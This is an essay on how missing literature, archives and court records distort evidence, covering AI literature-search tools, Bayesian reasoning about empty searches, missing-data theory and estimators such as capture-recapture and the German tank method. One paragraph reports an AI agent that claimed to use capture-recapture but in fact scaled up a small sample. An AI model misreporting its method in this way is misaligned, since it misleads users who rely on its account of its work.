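The structure of an antimalarial drug whose discovery later won a Nobel Prize first appeared in a Chinese-language paper. Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, use this example to question the assumption that anything important will be available in English. They recruited 38 native speakers of 16 languages to look for tests of conservation measures, such as removing an invasive species or closing a cave to tourists. These speakers checked the title and abstract of every paper in 326 journals, going back ten years for long-running journals, and covered 419,679 papers in all.

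Researchers found 1,234 non-English studies, compared with 4,412 in an existing database of English-language studies chosen by the same criteria. On a map divided into two-degree squares, the English studies covered 952 squares and the non-English studies added 238, an increase of 25 percent. The non-English studies also added 217 bird species (32 percent more than the English studies covered), 64 mammal species (9 percent) and 9 amphibian species (5 percent). One Japanese study, for example, reported that relocation worked for the endangered Blakiston's fish owl.

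In ten of the 16 languages, the studies tended to have weaker designs than the English ones. A weak study may count a bird population only after the nest boxes went up, with no comparison site. Adding such studies widens coverage but lowers average quality, though for some species they may be the only evidence.

Amano and colleagues counted studies but did not test whether the extra ones change any conclusions. Konno and colleagues tested this on a much smaller scale. They identified 40 ecological meta-analysis articles with at least one author at a Japanese institution. Even among these, 36 included only English-language studies. Three included enough studies in both English and Japanese, and these contained four usable meta-analyses.

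One analysis examined how abandoning rice fields affects wildlife. The English-language studies alone showed a positive average effect on biodiversity, while the Japanese studies, and all the studies combined, showed a negative one. Abandonment does the most harm to plants, amphibians and fish, and almost all the results on these groups were in Japanese. When Konno and colleagues accounted for the type of species, the difference between the languages was no longer significant. A review limited to English would have reached the wrong conclusion because it would have missed most of the evidence on plants, amphibians and fish.

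The other three meta-analyses did not all shift the same way. Without the Japanese studies, the effect of light on how long leaves live looked 7 percent stronger, while the effect of forest thinning on saplings looked 29 percent weaker, although that difference between languages was not statistically significant. Four meta-analyses are too few to show how often such changes happen. Konno and colleagues also treated several results from one study as independent, which makes chance differences more likely to be mistaken for real ones.

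In conventional medicine, language usually matters much less. Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues (2021), in *Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications*, pooled earlier tests and found that an English-only rule changed statistical significance in 23 of 259 meta-analyses (9 percent). The change was usually from significant to non-significant and did not affect the review's conclusions. One reason may be that medical trials all concern the same species. The GRADE Working Group (2021), which sets standards for rating medical evidence, notes that the effect seems to be greater in complementary medicine, perhaps because more of its studies are in languages other than English.

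Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*, checked 70 reports by the German agency that assesses medical treatments. Removing the non-English publications changed conclusions in four of them, affecting 13 outcomes. For 12 of these, no usable data remained. For the other, two studies disagreed about whether a machine that moves the shoulder after surgery reduces pain. Removing the German study left only the favourable English one, so the evidence hinted at a benefit. All ten studies that made a difference had a high risk of bias, so the original conclusions weren't necessarily more accurate. The agency now includes only publications in English or German.

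These tests remove studies from finished reviews, so they can't measure the effect of studies that the reviewers never found. *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, a Cochrane review, added a Chinese database to its search because many relevant trials came from China. Of the 267 studies in the updated review, 133 were in Chinese. A removal test on the earlier version would have missed any trials that only the Chinese database supplied.

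The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Older medical research found that authors tended to send significant results to English-language journals, so reading only those journals would exaggerate effects. But *Trimethylamine N-oxide and major adverse cardiac and cerebrovascular events*, a meta-analysis of heart disease and a substance in the blood, found that Chinese studies generally reported stronger effects than the others. It also estimated that the studies missing from the literature were all negative. Adding more Chinese papers could therefore have pushed the average further from the truth.

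AI makes it easier to read foreign-language papers. *Closing the Language Gap in HEOR Reviews* (2026) reports that an AI tool helped reviewers find relevant Chinese abstracts and left far fewer for people to read. But a model can only screen the abstracts a database supplies. Amano and colleagues note that Web of Science and Scopus, two large subscription catalogues, leave out many non-English journals.

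### Papers behind paywalls

A search tool can often get only the title and abstract of a paywalled paper. If a trial measured pain after six weeks and after a year, but the abstract gives only the six-week result, a tool limited to abstracts cannot determine whether the benefit lasted. The abstract may also omit how many patients dropped out, which side effects were recorded, or whether teenagers' results were reported separately. Authors put their most striking results in the abstract, so relying on abstracts probably makes treatments look better than they are.

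A tool that reads full papers, but only free ones, has a different weakness. If 40 of 100 papers on a treatment are open access, it can accurately summarize the findings of those 40 but cannot check whether the other 60 agree. The direction of any bias depends on who pays to make papers free, and there is no general reason to expect it to favour one conclusion.

Sometimes little evidence is lost when a search tool lacks a paper's full text. For *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, the reviewers used Elicit, an AI tool that searches for papers and extracts data from them. In its search on young people, Elicit picked out 20 candidates but had no full text for ten. The reviewers judged six of these potentially relevant from their abstracts and obtained the full texts. None met all the criteria for direct evidence, though three were useful as related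 evidence. The reviewers could check this only because they knew which full texts Elicit lacked.

### Books, theses and reports

Evidence also appears outside journals, in theses, conference papers, official reports and books, where reviewers often don't look. Of the 129 reviews in *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, only 28 searched for dissertations. Dissertations made up 11 of the 144 studies (7.6 percent) in the reviews on child development and psychosocial problems. In the 95 reviews on infections, they made up 4 of 636 studies, but only 6 of those reviews had searched for them.

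A tool's choice of database can exclude the same material. *MetaSyn* (2026) tests AI systems on 422 published meta-analyses, using papers from PubMed, the US government's free medical database. Its developers couldn't match every included study to a PubMed record. They think this is partly because clinical meta-analyses, especially on cancer, often also draw on the subscription database Embase, trial registries and conference proceedings.

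Theses and reports can contain null results that journals turned down, so leaving them out probably exaggerates effects, as publication bias does. The effect of leaving out books is harder to measure. Someone studying why people have fewer children may find long interviews about housing and work in books, which tools designed around journal articles are likely to miss.

### Incomplete catalogue records

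Search tools also depend on metadata, the catalogue information about a publication, such as its DOI (a permanent identifier) and each author's ORCID (a personal identifier). A paper with incomplete metadata is harder for software to find, link and count.

*Two Vocabularies, One Phenomenon* (2026) tests whether such gaps favour one way of looking at a subject. It compares two sets of titles about human reproduction in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. Terms such as "infertility" and "in vitro fertilization" define the clinical set, while terms such as "childlessness" and "fertility intentions" define the social set.

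| | Clinical terms | Social terms |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 101,645 | 3,646 |
| Has an ORCID | 67.6% | 58.3% |
| Books, chapters and dissertations | 6% | 15% |
| Open access | 43.1% | 41.3% |
| Full text in a repository | 22.6% | 30.1% |
| Passes all six metadata checks | 5.4% | 5.6% |

The paper concludes that the two framings have "radically different completeness", but its figures don't support such a strong claim. The clinical records more often have an ORCID, while the social ones more often have full text in a repository, and almost equal shares pass all six checks. The large difference is in the number of publications, partly because "fecundity" is a standard term in ecology, so a title search for it also returns papers about fish and insects.

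The paper argues that AI tools will therefore favour fertility treatment over explanations such as housing, care and economic security. That is plausible, since a tool that draws on both sets without adjusting for their size will mostly find clinical papers. But the study didn't test any tools, and acknowledges that this is the next step. Some AI searches may reduce the problem, because they match meaning as well as exact words. *Searching smarter, not harder*, a case study of two such tools, found relevant papers that didn't use the search terms and that an ordinary search of titles and abstracts could have missed.

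### AI search tools compared with conventional searches

In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) put the questions from four existing reviews to Elicit in February and March 2025. For each question, Elicit retrieved the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, then screened them against the review's criteria. Lau and Golder measured sensitivity, the share of all known eligible studies that a search finds, and precision, the share of its results that are eligible. Sensitivity combines coverage and recall, because a study counts as missed whether it was outside Elicit's database or inside it but not found.

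The third column below is calculated from their published counts.

| Review | Sensitivity of original search | Elicit, first 500 papers | Elicit, after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 96.6% | 46.6% | 27.6% |
| Cost-effectiveness of exercise schemes | 98.0% | 47.1% | 25.5% |
| Drugs used in fertility treatment | 92.3% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Breast reconstruction | 91.1% | 53.3% | 35.6% |

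After screening, Elicit's average sensitivity was 39.5 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for the original searches. The second figure overstates the original searches' sensitivity because it leaves out studies that both methods missed. On average, 81 percent of the studies that Elicit failed to retrieve were in the database it searches, so most of these failures came from the search rather than from gaps in the database. During screening, Elicit also rejected some eligible vaping reviews because it could not confirm the participants' ages, and some exercise studies because it could not confirm that they concerned Britain. The full papers presumably settled these points, since the human reviewers had included the studies.

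Elicit's average precision was 41.8 percent, against 7.55 percent for the original searches, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Elicit's was measured after screening and the other before it. Only about 6 percent of Elicit's first 500 papers were known to be eligible. Its short final lists are still useful for a quick start, and they contained 11 eligible studies that the original reviews had missed. Four of these were fertility trials that appeared in neither Embase nor MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed.

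Elicit appears to have improved since. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 study by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues at Pfizer and Elicit, reports that the search stage found, on average, 95.0 percent of the studies included in each of 888 Cochrane reviews. Screening kept 96.9 percent of relevant abstracts and 99.5 percent of relevant full papers. If these rates multiply, the whole process would keep about 92 percent of relevant studies, just above the 90 percent that Lau and Golder give as the minimum for a systematic review.

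However, Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a working DOI, which theses and older reports often lack. They tested full-text screening only on open-access papers. They also used the titles of finished reviews as search queries, which describe the subject more precisely than most users would. The test therefore excluded much of the material that catalogues and paywalls hide, so the 95 percent figure doesn't measure coverage of all the evidence.

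General-purpose tools are less dependable. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Leon and Kudelka, 2026) compared results from four widely available tools with a librarian's list built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Each of the sixteen runs asked for 20 papers. Some runs used an ordinary question. In others, the tool wrote a Boolean query (search terms joined by words such as AND and OR), which the researchers ran in Scopus. The ordinary questions often produced fewer papers than requested, faulty references and little overlap with the librarian's list. Boolean queries gave more results that the researchers could verify, but repeated runs still returned different sets of papers. Leon and Kudelka conclude that a list can be unstable even when every reference in it is correct.

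A correct list can also be skewed towards well-known papers. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* compared ChatGPT-5, three specialist AI tools and PubMed on four cardiology topics. The typical paper from ChatGPT-5 had 130 citations, compared with 31 for PubMed. Favouring well-known papers may help a doctor who wants the main trials, but it makes an obscure study with an inconvenient result harder to find. Of the 59 studies in four human-written reviews of the same topics, 26 did not appear in any of the five tools' results, though each tool usually returned only about ten papers per query.

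Short lists can also give a false sense of completeness. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that AI tools gave different users different papers, yet often repeated the same ones when a user asked for more. Someone who asks three times for more studies and keeps getting the same five may reasonably but wrongly conclude that no others exist.

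## When finding nothing is evidence that nothing exists

Failing to find something is good evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it if it did. A glance into a garage is enough to tell that there is no car inside, but it reveals almost nothing about whether a lost earring is there, because a glance would probably miss an earring.

### How to calculate what a failed search shows

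Suppose someone wants to know whether anybody warned the mill town's council about a cracked boiler, and a search finds no warning. Let p be the probability, before the search, that someone gave a warning. Let r be the probability that the search would find a record of a warning if someone had given one. Assume the search never returns a warning if nobody gave one.

An empty result can come about in two ways. Either someone gave a warning and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − r), or nobody gave one, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that there was a warning after all is the share of empty results that come from missed warnings:

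P(warning | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If p is 50 percent, 500 of 1,000 similar towns had a warning. If r is 90 percent, the search finds 450 of those warnings and misses 50. It finds nothing in 550 towns, 50 of which had a warning, so finding nothing lowers the probability that a town had a warning from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

Now suppose that clerks wrote down 80 percent of the warnings, archives have digitized 10 percent of those records, and the search finds 90 percent of what is digital. Then r is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 7.2 percent. Of the 500 warnings, clerks wrote down 400, archives have digitized 40, and the search finds 36. The search finds nothing for 964 towns, 464 of which had a warning, so the probability that a town with an empty search had a warning is still about 48 percent.

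It is a mistake to use the search's recall, here 90 percent, as r unless clerks recorded every warning and archives digitized every record. In this example, even a perfect search tool would raise r only from 7.2 to 8 percent, and the probability would still be about 48 percent.

The starting probability also matters. This table gives the probability that there was a warning after a search has found nothing.

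| r | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 89.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

If a warning was very likely to begin with, even a search with an r of 90 percent leaves the question open.

If a search has probability r of finding a warning that exists, an empty result multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − r. Further empty searches multiply the odds again only if the searches fail for unrelated reasons. If someone starts at even odds, asks a chatbot three times without success, and gives each attempt a 90 percent chance of finding an existing warning, they will put the probability that one exists at 0.1 percent. But if all three attempts searched the same collection, which holds 8 percent of the warnings, the probability can't be below about 48 percent.

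A search can return a warning that nobody gave, perhaps because a model made up a letter. If such false finds are equally likely whether or not there was a real warning, they make empty results rarer by the same proportion in both cases, and the formula still holds. However, they make a hit much weaker evidence. Without false finds, a single hit settles the question. If r is 7.2 percent and false finds turn up 10 percent of the time, a hit raises the probability that there was a real warning only from 50 to 62 percent.

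In McAlister's First Circuit figures, the three commercial databases together held 372 of the 625 ordinary appeals, so r was only about 60 percent even for a flawless search of all three. If a lawyer initially thought the court was as likely as not to have issued a particular ruling, and such a search found nothing, the lawyer should still have put the chance that the ruling existed at about 29 percent.

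### What absence of evidence can show

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in a 2009 paper that the slogan "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true. He relied on the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. An expedition is more likely to find a fossil of an intermediate form if two species share an ancestor than if they don't. Because the chances of finding and not finding one add up to 1, the expedition is less likely to find no such fossil if the species share an ancestor. Failing to find one is therefore some evidence against a common ancestor.

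Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Econlib quotes, reaches the same conclusion from averages. The probability before a search is a weighted average of the probabilities after it, so if finding something raises the probability, finding nothing must lower it. In the 1,000 towns, a warning is certain in the 36 where the search succeeds and 48 percent likely in the other 964, which averages to the original 50 percent.

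Sober suggested reading the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as a claim that finding nothing is often only very weak evidence of absence. Fossils form rarely, so a search would probably miss even a species that had existed, and finding no fossil hardly changes the odds that it did. On this reading, the slogan is good advice for most searches of thinly digitized archives.

Strevens replies that people who mean "weak evidence" could say so, and offers another reading, that absence is not *objective* evidence. The chance of finding a fossil depends on where the animal lived, how it died and what happened to the rock, and scientists give different probabilities to each of these. They agree that a miss makes the animal's existence less likely but disagree about how much, so they can't tell whether the animal never existed or they haven't looked hard enough. The same could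 happen with the boiler, even if the archive is fully digitized and the search is perfect. After an empty search, a historian who thinks that clerks wrote down nine warnings in ten will put the probability that there was a warning at 9 percent, while one who thinks they wrote down one in ten will put it at 47 percent.

This objection is serious, but some parts of r are less subjective than others. Researchers can estimate how much of an archive is digital and how much a search tool misses. The share of events that anybody wrote down is much harder to estimate, and disagreements like the one between the two historians will often persist.

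A find doesn't have this problem, because if there are no false finds, one letter proves that there was a warning, whatever the value of r. Strevens shows that the uncertain steps can also cancel out when a find supports a broader hypothesis. Suppose a historian wants to know whether the mill's owners were careless, and thinks that careless owners had a 60 percent chance of prompting a warning and careful ones 20 percent. Finding a warning triples the odds that they were careless, because r appears in both chances and cancels (0.6r / 0.2r = 3). Finding none multiplies the odds by (1 − 0.6r) / (1 − 0.2r), which cuts them by 44 percent if r is 90 percent but by only 3 percent if r is 7.2 percent. In the case of a find, r cancels only if letters about careless owners survive as often as letters about careful ones, which is doubtful if careless owners burned their post.

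Strevens also leaves out cases where the search never took place, as when an expedition's truck breaks down on the way to the fossil fields. Such cases give no evidence either way. Neither does a chatbot's search that times out or runs into a paywall, although the user may see the same "no results found" message as after a completed search that found nothing.

Sober thought that finding intermediate fossils supports common ancestry far more than gaps in the fossil record count against it. Nunley, in *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*, accepts common ancestry but objects that this doesn't answer the most serious challenge from the fossil record, particularly for theories of gradual change. The objection has some merit, because many absences that are each weak evidence can together be strong evidence. If residents wrote to complain about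 the mill every week for a year, and each letter had an independent 7.2 percent chance of being found, there would be only a 2 percent chance of finding none of the 52. But archives tend to scan whole series, so a single decision about what to scan may explain why many letters are missing. If all 52 letters are in one series that had a 10 percent chance of being scanned, there is at least a 90 percent chance of finding none.

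### When "I would have heard about it by now" is a good reason

People draw conclusions from silence all the time without calculating anything. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied this reasoning in several works, including the essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, sets out the five conditions that Goldberg considers jointly sufficient for such a belief, if true, to count as knowledge:

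- Some group of people, such as reporters, tends to report on matters of this kind.
- They reliably discover the facts and make them public.
- They have had enough time to do so.
- The person has in fact heard nothing.
- The person would have come across a report if there had been one.

A football fan who follows the sports news can know that Lionel Messi hasn't joined Real Madrid, because all five conditions hold. Someone who asks a chatbot whether anyone objected to a county's new quarry may meet only one of them, having heard of no objections. If no reporter covers the county, the first two conditions fail. If the newspaper did report the objections but blocks crawlers, the last one fails. Timing is a particular problem for knowledge a model gets from training, because a model whose training data ends in September 2024 has seen little of what people eventually wrote about that August.

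*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) describes the ideal case, in which a source nearly always supplies evidence for a claim if the claim is true, and only if it is true. When such a source doesn't supply enough evidence to justify believing a claim, that absence justifies believing the claim is false. This is compatible with Sober's view, because the paper describes sources with an r close to 1, whereas Sober's fossils have a very low r. Pedersen and Kallestrup also discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's further requirement that news spread beyond whoever first gathers it, for example from a reporter to a global agency and then to national ones. They agree with it but think their own conditions already imply it. A letter that a clerk has filed correctly in an archive can still fail Gelfert's requirement.

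In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes how this reasoning goes wrong. A friend flatly denied that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, saying he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had given it little coverage. Goldberg adds that many people still expect the local coverage they had before so many newspapers closed. The same reasoning is now unreliable because r has fallen without their noticing.

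Philosophers disagree about how far such knowledge depends on the community. Goldberg argues that two people with identical thoughts can differ in how reliable their beliefs are, because one lives among better reporters. Palermos replies that reliable reasoners in different communities would have different expectations, so each person's reliability depends on whether they have adjusted to the coverage available. Palermos would still give the community part of the credit, since its reporters intend people to rely on them. On either view, expectations formed by reading national news don't automatically suit a chatbot that has little information about the user's county.

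In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) extends Goldberg's reasoning to science. Levy argues that if an objection to an expert consensus were any good, experts would have dealt with it, and if it had changed their minds, the public would have heard. Levy accepts that this fails for obscure subjects and fine details. For example, a layperson who sees a video that gives a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini can't dismiss it just because the news hasn't reported a change in expert opinion.

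Levy concludes that silence is still a good guide "when and where it really matters", meaning for the broad claims behind public policy. That seems right for the question of whether the climate is warming. But an obscure question can also matter a great deal to the people it affects. Whether anyone reported a cracked boiler, for example, matters to everyone who works near it. Levy also points out that people can wrongly believe they have good coverage, and that this feels the same as having it.

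### Records that are missing because of their content

So far, r has been a single number, but the chance that a record survives can depend on what is in it. The statistician Donald Rubin distinguished several ways data can go missing, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, the lost readings are *missing completely at random*, because every reading had the same chance of being lost. If the scale fails more often on soft floors, but someone noted the floor each time and the failures are otherwise random, the readings are *missing at random*. If it fails more often with heavy objects, they are *missing not at random*, because the chance of losing a reading depends on the reading itself.

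The middle term is confusing, since losses that are "missing at random" can follow a clear pattern. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that even statisticians had used it inconsistently. But the distinction is useful because analysts can often correct for a pattern they can see. Of the mill town's 1,000 letters, 250 are typed and 750 handwritten. Suppose software can read 24 of the typed letters, 5 of them complaints, and 15 of the handwritten ones, 13 of them complaints. Complaints make up only 46 percent of these 39 letters. If the losses within each group don't depend on content, a historian can weight the two groups by their true sizes:

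0.25 × 5/24 + 0.75 × 13/15 = 0.70

That matches the true figure of 70 percent. The method needs a count of each kind of letter and at least some readable letters of each kind, because without any readable handwritten letters there is nothing to weight.

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when an analyst can safely ignore the cause of the gaps. For Bayesian methods, the data must be missing at random, and whatever governs the losses must be distinct from the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. But *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) points out that nobody can test whether data are missing at random. Suppose 100 letters survive out of 200, and 40 of the survivors are complaints. If the losses were random, about 40 percent of the original letters were complaints. If a clerk threw away 100 complaints, the figure was 70 percent, yet the surviving letters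 are the same in both cases. Rubin advised statisticians to "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data far more often".

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends investigating why the gaps exist or calculating the result under different assumptions. Suppose the council's archive is fully digitized and the search has 90 percent recall. If clerks kept 80 percent of all letters, including warnings about the boiler, an empty search lowers the probability of a warning from 50 to 22 percent. If they kept only 10 percent of letters that could embarrass the council, it falls only to 48 percent. The archive's overall coverage could be almost the same in both cases, so r has to be the chance of finding this kind of record.

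A gap can be evidence that something happened. Suppose a month's minutes go missing 2 percent of the time when the council has nothing to hide and 20 percent of the time when it has something to hide. If a historian finds every month's minutes except those for the month before the boiler burst, the gap multiplies by ten the odds that the council had something to hide. The inference depends on knowing that the minutes once existed, which a failed keyword search can't establish.

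Historians have long worked with records that are missing because of what they would have contained. Trouillot thought of silencing as something people do. An essay on Trouillot quotes him as writing that one "‘silences’ a fact or an individual as a silencer silences a gun". A chapter of his book concerns Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born colonel in the Haitian Revolution. Henry Christophe, a rival who later became king, had Sans Souci killed and then built a palace called Sans Souci, which is now much better known than the man. A researcher who finds little about the colonel's views can't conclude from this that he had little to say, because the rivalry that led to his death also helped determine whose story survived.

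Some silences of this kind arise without anyone destroying evidence. A clerk may see no reason to write down a labourer's complaint, and a labourer who expects the clerk to ignore it may not bother to complain. These silences are harder to handle than the gaps in most statistical work, because a statistician's table usually has visible blanks, such as a missing patient weight, while an archive has no list of the letters people were afraid to write. A historian who suspects that mill workers kept quiet about the boiler has to look elsewhere, perhaps in the mill's repair bills or the evidence at an inquest.

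## How to estimate what a collection or a search has missed

The failed-search formula depends on r, the chance that a search would find a record if one existed. Researchers can't look r up, but they can often estimate parts of it by counting.

The result counts that search tools display are little help in estimating what a search has missed. *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?* (Tay, 2026) describes a trial of the AI search on JSTOR, a digital library of journals and books, which showed 52 results selected from 10,526. Tay thinks the larger number is most likely the number of candidates the software considered before ranking them, not a count of everything relevant. A search by meaning gives every document in a collection some degree of similarity to the question, so there is no natural cutoff for counting matches.

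### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate how many fish a lake holds by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. This method, capture-recapture, also works for documents. Say that one search finds 60 relevant letters, a second finds 50, and 30 letters are in both sets. The second search found half of the first one's 60 letters. If it was just as good at finding letters that the first one missed, it found half of all the relevant letters. It found 50, so there should be about 100:

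N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each search found, and m is the number both found. Together the searches found 80 different letters, so both missed about 20. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, works better when the numbers are small and gives an estimated total of 99 here. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses it to estimate how many infections nobody reported.

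The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. If the two searches shared only three letters, the formula would give 1,000. It would give 1,500 if they shared two and 750 if they shared four.

A worse problem is that two searches tend to find the same easy documents, and asking the same chatbot twice is an extreme case. Suppose there are 200 relevant letters, 80 cleanly typed and 120 in faint handwriting, and each search finds 70 percent of the typed letters and 10 percent of the handwritten ones. Each search finds 68 letters, about 40 of them shared, so the formula estimates a total of about 114. The searchers would think they had missed 19 letters when they had missed 104.

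Other mistakes push the estimate up. If 10 of the second search's 50 letters are irrelevant, and none of these is among the 30 shared ones, the correct estimate is 60 × 40 / 30, or 80, not 100. The estimate is also too high when items found by one search are less likely to be found by the other. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe an attempt to count citations in mathematics textbooks by looking for theorems cited by label and for theorems cited by name. A citation needs only one or the other, so the two lists overlapped little and the estimated total was probably too high.

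In most document searches, the more likely problem is that searchers favor the same easy material. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that the overlap between searchers' picks still gives a minimum for the number of documents missed in that case. In their invented example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Of the acceptable papers that the third reviewer passes over, the first reviewer alone picks 30, the second alone picks 30, and both pick 6. If acceptable papers picked by one of these two are at least as likely as the rest to be picked by the other, the three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. Their recall is therefore at most 120/270, or 44 percent.

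The overlap doesn't show how low recall could be. All 800 rejected papers might be acceptable, in which case recall would be 13 percent. Adding reviewers who think alike doesn't help, and neither does unanimity. Chang and Zhang show that agreement alone isn't enough to tell a correct consensus from a shared mistake.

With three or more searches, analysts can model some of the dependence between them, but the estimate of missing references varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues applied two models to the searches behind two medical reviews. The models estimated 82 and 127 missing references for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

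Repeats within a single collection can serve the same purpose as overlap between two. In one task in *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a set of research exercises for AI, an AI agent had to estimate how many different valuable documents several sources held. On its first attempt, the agent wrote that it was using capture-recapture but instead scaled up a small sample. After criticism, it drew 450 times from one source and got 391 different documents, of which 336 appeared once and 51 twice. Chao's estimator, a standard formula, estimates the number of unseen documents as the square of the number seen once divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 336² / (2 × 51), or about 1,100, which added to the 391 already found gives a total of about 1,500. Someone who asks an AI system for such an estimate should check that it has done the calculation it names.

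### Sampling what a search rejected

A more dependable way to measure recall is to read a random sample of the documents that the search did not return. Suppose a search of 51,000 documents returns 1,000, all relevant, and leaves 50,000. Someone reads 1,000 of those 50,000, chosen at random, and finds 5 relevant ones. That is 0.5 percent, which implies 250 in the whole pile:

recall = 1,000 / (1,000 + 250) = 80%

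Lawyers who use software to find evidence call the 0.5 percent *elusion*. Unlike the overlap method, sampling doesn't depend on how the search works or whether two searches resemble each other. In Chang and Zhang's example, experts would need to read 192 of the 800 rejected papers to estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95 percent confidence, no matter how many AI reviewers there were.

The main drawback is that a precise estimate takes a lot of reading. If a sample of 1,000 contains five relevant documents, the pile could contain anywhere from about 80 to 580, so the recall in the example could be anywhere from 63 to 92 percent. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) notes that a good estimate can require a sample so large that the software saves no work. Even if a sample of 1,000 contains no relevant documents, the search could still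 have missed up to about 150.

Legal teams have sometimes used one sample size as if it suited every case. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation on the number". For 50,000 documents, that margin is 1,000 documents either way, as many as the search found. The margin is narrower when relevant documents are rare, but at an elusion of 0.5 percent it would still be about 140 documents either way.

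Repeating a sampling test until it gives a good result makes it unreliable. Some teams stop as soon as a sample of the remaining documents contains nothing relevant, and otherwise search further and draw a new sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) cites a detailed analysis of how this fails. If 1 percent of the remaining documents are relevant, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. A team that draws up to five such samples has a 90 percent chance of getting one with no relevant documents, even if it finds nothing new between samples.

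The reader also has to judge the sample very accurately. If they wrongly mark one in 200 irrelevant documents as relevant, the 1,000 sampled documents will seem to contain 10 relevant ones, and the estimate of missed documents will double to 500.

### How case numbers show what Chinese courts withhold

Sampling requires access to the rejected documents. For unreleased court judgments, researchers can sometimes estimate how many are missing by using the numbers that clerks assigned before anyone decided what to publish.

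The method dates from the Second World War, when the Allies wanted to know how many tanks Germany was making. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, explain how statisticians used the serial numbers on tanks. If the numbers start at 1 and run without gaps, and the highest of k observed numbers is m, the best estimate of the total is:

N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China's Courts* gives an example in which a court's visible case numbers are 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11. Four numbers below 11 are missing, so the average gap before each of the seven visible numbers is 4/7. The last case number is probably about one average gap above 11, so the estimated total is 11.6, which rounds to 12. The court has published 7 of an estimated 12 cases.

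Chinese courts have had to post their judgments on a central website since 2014, with exceptions such as state secrets and mediated disputes. The site held more than 166 million judgments in July 2026. According to Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, courts don't systematically publish their individual case totals, so the site's size doesn't show how many judgments are missing. But each division of a court, such as the one for first-instance criminal cases, numbers its cases consecutively, restarting each year. This let the researchers apply the tank method division by division to more than 140 million judgments from 3,638 courts.

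Wu and Yang estimate that from 2013 to 2018, Chinese courts published about 68 percent of criminal cases, 57 percent of administrative cases (mostly disputes with government agencies) and 40 percent of civil cases. Courts in Xinjiang and Tibet often published much less than coastal courts. The published share fell substantially across the country from 2021. Uploads have partly recovered since 2024, but they don't yet know in which regions or types of case.

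To check the method, the team gathered 110 true totals from courts' annual reports and internal statistics for Henan province. The median error was 4.1 percent for criminal cases and 9.5 percent for civil and administrative cases. These errors are small enough to distinguish a court that publishes 80 percent of its cases from one that publishes 40 percent. Half the errors were larger than these medians, so an estimate for a single court in a single year deserves more caution.

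The method works well even when a court withholds cases by subject. If it withholds every land dispute, the published cases that arrived before and after each dispute still reveal the gaps in the numbering. But the estimate will be too low if the court withholds its latest cases. A division that numbered 1,200 cases but posted nothing filed after September might show 900 as its highest number, and the estimate would be close to 900. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) describes the equivalent risk, that older tanks might have been sent to fronts where the Allies captured few. A single mistyped case number can also inflate the estimate, because the formula relies heavily on the highest number. The method can't be used for a division that has published nothing.

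Researchers can know exactly how many cases are missing without knowing what those cases were about. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, a study of criminal judgments that disappeared from the site, concludes that officials deleted them for overlapping and often ad hoc reasons, including the courts' image and fear of copycat crimes. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that the deleted judgments resembled the rest.

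### The World Bank's test of its own search tool

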